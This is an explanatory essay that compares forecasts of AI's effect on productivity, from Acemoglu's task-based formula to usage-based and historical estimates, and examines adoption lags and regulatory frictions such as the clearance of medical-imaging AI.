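The formula applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When some kind of work becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by roughly that work's share of the economy multiplied by the saving:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving there

Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its income on handling insurance claims, and AI cuts the cost of handling them by 10 percent. The country can then produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. If AI affects many tasks, forecasters multiply each task's share of income by its percentage cost saving and add the results. As Korinek and colleagues point out, the gain in TFP depends only on how far costs fall, not on whether AI helps workers or replaces them, although that difference matters a great deal for wages.

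The theorem assumes efficient markets, in which prices reflect both what work costs and what it adds to output. If a licensing rule keeps legal advice scarce and expensive, letting more people provide it would bring an extra gain that the formula misses.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending usually changes too. Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the elasticity is below one, each task remains essential, and people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks that have become cheap, so further savings on those tasks matter less.

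Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5. In their three runs to 2030, the formula gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.3 and 15.5 percent, while the full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The approximation error grows with the size of the gain, so it has almost no effect on a forecast as low as Acemoglu's.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated the effect of AI on US productivity over ten years from four numbers.

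1. **AI can affect 20 percent of tasks.** This figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could speed up each task in a catalogue of US occupations.
2. **Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years.** Multiplying by the first number gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. The 23 percent comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images, rather than of language models.
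3. **AI reduces labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent.** This is the average from two experiments. In one, professional writers finished about 40 percent faster with AI. In the other, call-centre workers resolved 14 percent more problems per hour.
4. **Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value produced.** AI does not make the rest, such as offices and machinery, any cheaper. A 27 percent saving on labour is therefore a saving of about 14.4 percent overall.

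Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft, from April 2024, gave 0.71 percent. Using a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent reproduces the older figure exactly, so the two versions differ because of the labour share rather than assumptions about how good AI is.

Acemoglu considers even this result too high. Both experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily because success is clearly measurable. Much of the later gain would have to come from harder tasks, such as decisions that depend heavily on context. If the savings on those tasks are smaller, the ten-year gain falls below 0.53 percent.

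### Aghion and Bunel's larger numbers

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, lists both sets of inputs side by side. The last column below shows Acemoglu's result if only one input changes.

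| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that work profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

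Of the formula's inputs, the share of the economy that AI can affect matters most. Raising that share alone to Aghion and Bunel's value triples Acemoglu's forecast, but only to 0.2 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's because they chose a higher value for every input, and the formula multiplies the inputs.

Two of the inputs, how much work AI can affect and how much it saves, mostly describe AI. Together they account for a factor of 4.4 in the gap between the forecasts. The profitability input accounts for another factor of 2.2, and it combines the price of AI with wages, installation costs and firms' willingness to change. Most of the gap is therefore a disagreement about AI, as Cunningham would expect. But both papers date from 2024 and neither assumes much better AI than existed then, so the disagreement is largely about what the same generation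 of systems could already do.

The share of tasks that AI affects depends partly on how "affected" is defined. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues use values from 20 to 50 percent of tasks, based on the range of ratings in a later version of Eloundou's study. The low end reflects a strict reading of what AI can do, and the high end a generous one. A forecaster who switches from the strict reading to the generous one can more than double the result without any new evidence about AI.

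Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate, 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, by comparing AI with electricity and with computers. This estimate does not use the task formula, so it gives their conclusion some separate support.

### The OECD and Penn Wharton estimates

In 2024, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated for the OECD that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Their TFP estimate is roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's, yet they assume that AI saves 30 percent of costs on each task, hardly more than his 27 percent. The difference must come mainly from how much work AI affects and from interactions between industries. In their model, cheaper accounting also lowers costs for every firm that buys accounting services. But industries that AI barely improves come to make up a larger share of the economy, which slows overall growth.

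A 2025 OECD paper extended the method to all G7 countries. It forecast labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, where AI use is likely to spread widely and industries such as finance are large. The gains in several other G7 countries were up to 50% smaller. Differences in AI adoption and industry mix can therefore change the forecast by a factor of two, even if every country has access to the same AI.

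The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) classifies 40 percent of US labour income as exposed to automation, about twice Acemoglu's share. It counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Penn Wharton also assumes that 23 percent of exposed tasks can be automated profitably, which leaves about 9 percent of the economy affected. It expects labour cost savings to grow from about 25 percent now to 40 percent over the coming decades, and it spreads adoption over time following historical patterns. It forecasts a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The largest contribution in any one year is 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. Its higher exposure estimate raises the forecast well above Acemoglu's, but slow adoption keeps the annual effect small.

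The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe also starts from Acemoglu's 23 percent. Three of the lowest forecasts in Cunningham's list therefore depend on one study of image-reading systems, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be. The European Central Bank's forecast uses the same framework but has its own ratings of 16,937 tasks, which researchers produced with the language model GPT-4. Its estimated gain for the euro area is 2.9 percent over ten years, more than four times Acemoglu's figure for the United States.

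### Estimates from conversations with AI

Experiments measure savings on a few chosen tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* uses 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI system. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the work would take a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the typical saving was about 80 percent. In one of the most extreme cases, a user took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum that Claude estimated would take a person 4.5 hours.

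The researchers matched the conversations to a catalogue of occupational tasks and weighted each task by its share of US wages. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Assuming that the whole economy adopts current AI over ten years, they calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by an extra 1.1. The TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's.

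By a rough calculation, the gain on each task accounts for a factor of six in the difference between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's forecasts, and the share of work affected accounts for a factor of about 2.4. Anthropic's result implies that AI affects about 11 percent of the wage bill, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, because Anthropic does not reduce the total for work that would be unprofitable to automate. Slightly different labour shares make up the rest. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) instead attributes the whole difference to how much faster AI makes each task.

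The larger measured saving accounts for a factor of about three in that sixfold difference, and the choice of formula accounts for a factor of about two. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of cost saved, so an 80 percent saving would count as 0.80. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up. Work that takes a fifth of the time is five times as fast, and the logarithm of five is 1.61. The two methods give similar results for Acemoglu's 27 percent saving (0.27 and 0.31), but for an 80 percent saving Anthropic's result is about twice as large.

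The logarithm fits work whose share of spending stays the same when it becomes cheaper, because people buy much more of it. The fraction fits work that people need in fixed amounts, such as settling windscreen claims. Most work is probably somewhere in between.

The 80 percent figure is also uncertain. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This shows that the estimates roughly separate long tasks from short ones, but not how much time AI saved. The conversations did not include the checking and correcting that people did afterwards, and people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well. Anthropic notes that earlier randomised trials mostly found smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and that some found AI slowed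 people down.

Anthropic corrected for some of these problems in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It used a million conversations and a separate sample from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. It reduced the gain on each task according to how often Claude failed at it, then allowed for parts of a job that AI does not speed up. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom.

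| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Conversations | Business software |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for Claude's failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Also allowing for tasks that cannot replace each other (elasticity of 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With both corrections, the estimates fall within the OECD's range for the United States. They would rise again if workers could easily shift towards whatever AI does best. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no allowance for failures, the gain is 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points a year.

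The cutoff for counting a task is less visible than either correction but affects the estimate more. The researchers included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the uncorrected estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. They chose the higher cutoff because it reproduced their earlier result of 1.8, so the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first. The higher cutoff is still more cautious, because 15 conversations about a task are weak evidence that everyone who does it could work several times faster.

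### Whether the inputs are out of date

Acemoglu's inputs describe AI from 2022 and 2023. The obvious criticism is that the forecast keeps AI's abilities fixed for ten years, even though they have improved enormously since then. Anthropic also assumes fixed abilities in its 1.8-point figure, which it presents as an exercise rather than a prediction.

Newer evidence makes some inputs look more outdated than others. Korinek and colleagues reviewed field trials and results from leading firms, and start their model in mid-2026 with a cost saving of 26 to 36 percent for each use of AI. Acemoglu's 27 percent is at the low end of that range. Although Korinek and colleagues work for or with Anthropic, their starting values are only about a quarter of the gain that Claude estimated from its own conversations, measured in logarithms. Even in their extreme run, the gain in 2030 is half of Claude's estimate.

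The assumed pace of use looks more out of date. The model starts with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 and people using it in 10 percent of cases. In the formula, those values give a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent since 2024. The economy would then already have about 40 to 60 percent of the gain that Acemoglu expected to take ten years. This estimate comes from usage data, not from a measured rise in national productivity, and it depends partly on how people use one company's product.

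The modest run shows the same difference in timing. In that run, by the start of 2030, AI performs 4 percent of the economy's work and cuts the cost of that work by about 26 percent. Acemoglu assumed 4.6 percent and 27 percent. The two calculations describe almost the same technology and produce almost the same total gain, but the modest run reaches it in six years.

Korinek and colleagues let each input change over time. They also have a separate input for use, which makes the source of a disagreement easier to find than Acemoglu's 23 percent does. If the price of AI fell by 90 percent, the 23 percent would rise even if firms adopted new technology no faster.

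The MIT Stone Center responds to the criticism by letting readers change each input in its calculator. The centre says that estimates may change as research advances and asks readers to send new studies. In the November 2026 version, Acemoglu's own column still contains 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent. Someone who thinks AI can now affect 60 percent of the economy can enter that figure and get a gain of 2 percent over ten years. Improved capability does not make Acemoglu's forecast large unless adoption or the saving per task also rises.

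### What no choice of inputs can include

Even with very high inputs, the formula gives a limited gain. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, cognitive occupations account for 62 percent of work. If AI affected all of that work, people used it every time, and each use more than doubled productivity, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 35 percent. Over ten years, that would add 3 percentage points a year to TFP growth and somewhat more to GDP growth. The extra growth would then stop, as it does in Boaz Barak's calculation for cognitive labour.

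Growth can be much faster for a short time if the inputs rise quickly. The MIT Stone Center averages the TFP gain in the extreme run over six years and gets 2.1 points a year. In the model, most of the gain comes at the end, and TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the year to 2030. The low forecasts usually divide a total by the number of years, which hides this kind of acceleration.

The formula also starts from a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the value of new products and new kinds of work. A new drug, for example, does not appear as a saving on any existing task. Penn Wharton warns that its forecast also leaves out improvements in quality.

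*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. It suggests that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields came to rely on computing power, even without a runaway feedback between AI and research. The research effect in the model by Korinek and colleagues is small, though probably a lower bound, which suggests that the omission matters less over a few years than over several decades. The formula alone cannot show how large the research effect might become.

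Anthropic's researchers note that electricity, computers and the internet raised productivity most when firms reorganised production around them, rather than when workers did their old tasks faster. Adding up savings on existing tasks leaves out the gains from reorganising, and also the time firms need to do it.

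## Steam, electricity and computers as guides to the speed of adoption

Economists who expect that reorganisation to take decades usually argue from history. Their argument has three steps.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity.
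3. AI will therefore take decades as well.

The conclusion concerns speed, not size. Someone can accept it and still expect AI to make the economy several times larger in the end.

### How speed changes a growth forecast

Suppose AI never improves beyond today's level, and everyone agrees that using it fully would raise productivity by 20 percent. If firms take five years to reach full use, productivity grows by an extra 3.7 percent a year. If they take 20 years, it grows by an extra 0.9 percent a year. The speed of adoption alone can therefore change the forecast of AI's contribution to annual growth by a factor of four.

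| Eventual productivity | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 3.7% a year | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Twice as high | 14.9% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Ten times as high | 58% | 12.2% | 5.9% | 2.9% |

These rates are averages. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so growth would be higher in the middle years.

A technology that raised productivity by 20 percent in total could not produce growth of 30 percent a year, however fast it spread. A much larger gain can still produce ordinary annual growth if adoption is slow. A technology that eventually made the economy ten times as productive would raise productivity by an average of less than 3 percent a year if it took 80 years to spread.

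### Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Few people on either side dispute the first step. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to have all three features. Use is growing, companies are building new products, such as coding assistants, around the core models, and the models keep improving.

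However, the label "general purpose technology" is little help in predicting timing. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", noting that other scholars had applied it to waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system. The definition doesn't require a long delay, so the case for one depends on what slowed each earlier technology.

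### Steam: eighty years, mostly spent improving the engine

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much stationary steam engines and railways added to the growth of British output per worker.

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
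| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its largest economic effect about 80 years after Watt's engine. In 1830, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of its capital stock.

Mill owners had good reason to keep their waterwheels while steam power was expensive. In a Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910 because engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold steam at high pressure. In most parts of the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water power until the 1850s.

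Most of steam's delay was in capability, since capability includes cost and reliability. Steam is therefore a poor guide to how long firms would take to adopt AI that already worked well and cheaply. Railways are a better guide. The first major line opened in 1830, Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. When steam's contribution to growth peaked, railways supplied about two-thirds of it.

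### Electricity: forty years and a new kind of factory

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying New York with electricity in 1882. In 1900, only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to Paul David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). By 1929, the motors' share was about 78 percent. According to Devine (1983), this was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

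Productivity gains came well after factories began adopting electric motors. By 1919 the motors supplied just over half of American factories' power, yet David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

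A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through heavy overhead shafts and belts. At first, many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The larger savings came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department's layout without stopping the others. An owner with a serviceable old factory had little reason to pay for all this, so the change came only when firms built new plants.

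This is the best historical case for the friction-heavy view, since the motor worked for decades before factories made full use of it. But just before the productivity surge, electricity from regional power stations became much cheaper, starting around 1914–17, and mass immigration from Europe stopped. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had new reasons to save labour and keep experienced workers. Measured from when power became cheap, the delay before the surge was only a few years.

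Rapid productivity gains in manufacturing helped give the country a good decade in the 1920s, but they did not transform national growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 76 percent in manufacturing over the decade and by about 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, in the whole private economy.

### Computers: a revival that lasted about a decade

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David responded in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing computers to electricity, arguing that firms had bought the machines but had not yet reorganized their work around them.

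The statistics then improved. Crafts's figures, taken from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, divide US labour productivity growth into the part due to computers and telecommunications and the part due to everything else.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing and telecoms equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
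| Other capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Other TFP | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounts for the whole acceleration of 0.9 points after 1995, but the sources of that growth fit David's parallel less well than its timing does. The growth came from buying far more computing equipment and from producing it more efficiently. If firms had finally reorganised around computers, much of the gain should have appeared as other TFP, which fell.

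Computing also accounts for half of productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, a period when Solow saw no sign of computers in the productivity statistics. The method weights equipment by its share of income, so this estimate depends on the assumption that firms earned a normal return on their computers. If they did, computers were already raising productivity, but weak growth elsewhere hid the effect. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

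The revival was short. Syverson's lecture slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), show that labour productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. If AI repeated the American computer boom, it would raise annual labour productivity growth by about one percentage point for roughly a decade.

### From three cases to a forecast

The measured delay before a technology raises productivity depends on the starting date. For computers, it is about 45 years from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, but about 23 years from 1973, a common date for the invention of the personal computer. For AI, a 40-year delay would end in the 1990s if counted from the first AI programs of the 1950s, in 2052 from the image-recognition advances of 2012, and in 2062 from the release of ChatGPT.

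David and Wright themselves rejected forecasts of this kind. In 1999 they argued that the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not whether or when a surge would come, because that would depend on business and policy decisions nobody had yet made. David still thought the comparison useful, and in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* he defended it against sceptics who saw little in common between the two technologies.

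### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a reason why a useful new technology might at first seem to lower productivity. To use it well, firms have to redesign procedures, retrain staff and develop new products. This work is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle 1,000 claims a year. For two years, ten of them stop settling claims and redesign the process around AI. The firm settles 90,000 claims a year instead of 100,000, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year, all 100 return to claims and settle 120,000 with the new process, so measured productivity rises by a third.

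Both figures are misleading. The ten employees were producing something valuable during the first two years, so the fall was not a real loss of productivity. The later jump is too large because it is measured from an artificially low base and leaves out the 20 person-years of work that went into achieving it. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J.

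Official figures understate an economy's productivity growth while firms are building these uncounted assets, and overstate it once firms mainly benefit from the assets they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for the uncounted assets associated with computer hardware and software, and found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure.

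The J-curve weakens the argument that weak productivity figures prove AI does little. Weak figures could come from a technology whose benefits are delayed or from one that has little effect, and telling these apart requires evidence from inside firms.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined US Census Bureau surveys of AI use in factories in 2017 and 2021 with almost ten years of performance data. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity. The researchers estimated a loss of about 44 percent for factories whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had the necessary skills.

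Some of this loss was real, whereas the insurer's productivity only appeared to fall. The factories held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. At older factories, about half of the loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well.

Early adopters that survived later grew faster. Employment grew by 0.8 percent over four years at firms with greater AI use but fell by 1.5 percent across manufacturing. Among younger factories, labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2021 was roughly 2 percent higher at those with greater AI use. The study supports the idea of a dip followed by growth, though the data do not show when the gains exceeded the losses. It covers prediction and machine-vision systems from before ChatGPT, which may have been harder to install than AI that follows written instructions.

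### Shorter lags, and what they measure

A common reply to the historical argument is that technologies now spread much faster. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They define the adoption lag as the time from a technology's invention until a country starts using it, and they infer it from the shape of the country's usage curve. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is already fairly flat implies an early start.

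The average lag was 47 years in that version of the paper and 45 in the published one, Comin and Hobijn (2010). The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world, so neither average is a forecast for the United States. The trend toward faster adoption matters more for AI. For every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average.

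Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
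| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Extending their trend over two centuries gives a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022. Extending their trend since 1990 gives less than two years, but that trend comes entirely from three generations of mobile network. The data for those networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it productively. Solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still spread slowly while it is expensive.

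A technology can also be adopted soon after its invention and still take a long time to raise productivity. The United States had commercial power stations within a few years of the light bulb, but its factories did not benefit fully until the 1920s. Technologies that arrive sooner are not necessarily used more, either. Fink and colleagues find that adoption lags fell by about two-thirds for each century later that a technology was invented, while the intensity of use rose by only 12 percent.

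The same distinction applies to the rapid consumer uptake of chatbots. On Justified Posteriors, Kevin Bryan described four stages in the adoption of any technology. First, individuals use it to do their existing tasks more efficiently. Second, an organisation uses it for an existing task. Third, the organisation takes up new tasks that the technology has made worthwhile. The fourth stage involves changes that also require suppliers, customers or regulators to act differently, as container shipping did. A student who uses AI for an essay is at the first stage. Bryan said he had not come across any large established organisation that had reached the third stage for anything important.

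Consumer uptake partly predicts productive use. It shows that people can operate the technology without much training, and it means that new employees already know how to use it. Because so much office work is individual reading and writing, the first stage alone could be worth more for AI than it was for electricity. But uptake is little help in predicting the later stages, and Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms still use AI only lightly or not at all.

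### Software and the old factory

AI reaches most offices through computers and internet connections they already have. An insurer does not need a new building to use it, so the largest delay in the adoption of electricity may not apply.

Those who expect slow adoption reply that firms have other things as hard to replace as a building. Old record systems, approval rules and job descriptions fit the way people work now, and a firm that adds AI without changing them is like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the shafts built for steam. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play", especially for established firms. Computers didn't need new buildings either, but their effect still took decades to appear.

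That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because there were few computers at first. According to David and Wright, computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that US businesses got from all their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 percent by 1990. Part of the delay was because computers, like steam engines before them, had to become cheap and good enough to buy in large numbers.

Young firms also have less to replace. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms coped better with AI than older ones, especially if they were start-ups pursuing growth. If such firms can win customers quickly, an industry can reorganise without waiting for every established company to do so, but it has to wait if reputation, licences or long contracts protect those companies.

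### AI that helps to install itself

Unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, sufficiently capable AI could help reorganize the business that adopts it. At an insurer, it could map procedures, rewrite old software, test the new process and train the staff. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu makes a related argument in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He says past machines automated small parts of production and required many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. AI that could do everything a person can would need fewer such changes, because it could take over a job as a new employee does, while the surrounding work stayed the same.

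British electrification shows that adoption can be much faster when others have already solved the problems. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. AI with access to what had worked at a thousand other insurers could put almost every firm in the follower's position.

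But Britain's manufacturing TFP grew more slowly, by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5 percent in the United States during the 1920s. David and Wright point to differences in management experience and schooling. Britain could copy the equipment faster than it could build up the experience and education needed to use it productively.

AI might supply some of that missing expertise too. It is less clear whether it could speed up Bryan's fourth stage, which is slow because people have to agree. Even a perfect plan for sharing records between insurers and garages needs the garages' consent, and some changes also need a regulator's. Self-installation would therefore save the most time on technical work and the least on negotiations between organisations.

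### A substitute for labour as the wrong kind of technology to compare

Besiroglu also rejects comparing AI to electricity. He thinks AI that could replace human labour belongs with the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution, each of which was followed by a sharp rise in growth. For most of history, he argues, a larger population produced more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported a still larger population. Electricity and computers did not change how quickly the supply of workers and inventors could grow, but AI would, because a company can build chips much faster than a society can raise people.

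Clancy accepts that this makes explosive growth possible but doubts that AI is so different from earlier automation. Cranes replaced dockworkers, and electronic computers replaced people who calculated by hand. Those machines also multiplied much faster than workers could, and rising wages gave firms more and more reason to automate the remaining work. Yet US growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century. Clancy adds that people don't usually attribute the earlier accelerations in growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu replies that past automation was gradual and partial, whereas AI could automate a large share of work within a few decades.

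Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution supports forecasts of a large eventual effect more than forecasts of a fast one. By Crafts's figures, British GDP grew by 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73. Growth quadrupled, which no later technology has matched, but this took most of a century. Farming took thousands of years to spread. Someone who expects AI to multiply growth within a decade can cite these cases as evidence that growth can multiply, but needs other evidence for the speed, such as how quickly companies can produce chips.

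East Asia is a closer match for capable AI that firms adopt quickly. From 1960 to 1995, output per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by about 6 percent a year, and so rose more than sevenfold. Comin and Hobijn show that these economies had been slow to adopt older technologies but took up those invented after 1950 about as fast as rich countries did. They mostly used existing technologies, although economists dispute how much of their growth came from better technology rather than heavy investment. Their record suggests that rapid deployment can sustain growth at three times the usual rate of a rich country for a generation. None of them grew by 30 percent a year, but they had no way to manufacture additional workers.

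## Regulation, liability and reorganisation as limits on deployment

AI that helps to install itself would remove some frictions much faster than others. It could not finish a five-year drug trial in a month or remove a legal requirement for a doctor's signature. How much of the case for slow deployment would still hold with very capable AI therefore depends on which frictions cause most of the delay.

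### How frictions respond to better AI

| Friction | Examples | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Following patients in a trial, building a power station, the years between elections | Small, because the time has to pass |
| Installation work | Connecting software, writing documentation, training staff | Large, because AI can do much of the work |
| Human requirements | Licences for doctors and lawyers, union staffing rules, a wish for a person to answer for mistakes | None until people change the rule or their minds |

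Suppose a hospital needs 36 months to introduce an AI system. It spends 18 months connecting the system to patient records and training staff, then 12 waiting for an approval and 6 negotiating new duties with its doctors. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the project takes just under 20 months, and even eliminating that stage would leave the 18 months of approval and negotiation.

Waiting time and installation work delay the gains from AI, but a requirement for human involvement can also limit the size of those gains. If a doctor has to sign every report, a hospital will still need doctors decades after it has installed an AI system.

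Many obstacles to deployment have several causes, and AI can remove only some of them. A drug trial involves paperwork, which AI can write, and months of watching patients, which it cannot shorten. Regulators also set the standard of proof and could change it, so part of the wait is a choice. A COVID-19 vaccine existed in January 2020, as Kevin Bryan noted on Justified Posteriors, but researchers needed much of that year to find out whether the vaccines worked. Bryan therefore went too far in blaming government for the whole delay before people received one. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year, when vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments had helped by paying for production before the results were in and letting companies overlap the stages of testing.

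### Medical images: from a working system to a smaller staff

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

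Approval has not been the main obstacle for narrow AI tools. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI by December 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, puts the total at more than 1,600 by September 2026, with radiology the largest group. Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on sale.

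That procedure rarely requires evidence that patients do better. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Accuracy on a set of images does not show what would happen to patients if no doctor looked, even if AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, as AI Frontiers states. Hospitals are therefore cautious partly because they are uncertain about AI's capability, and the trials that could settle the question take time.

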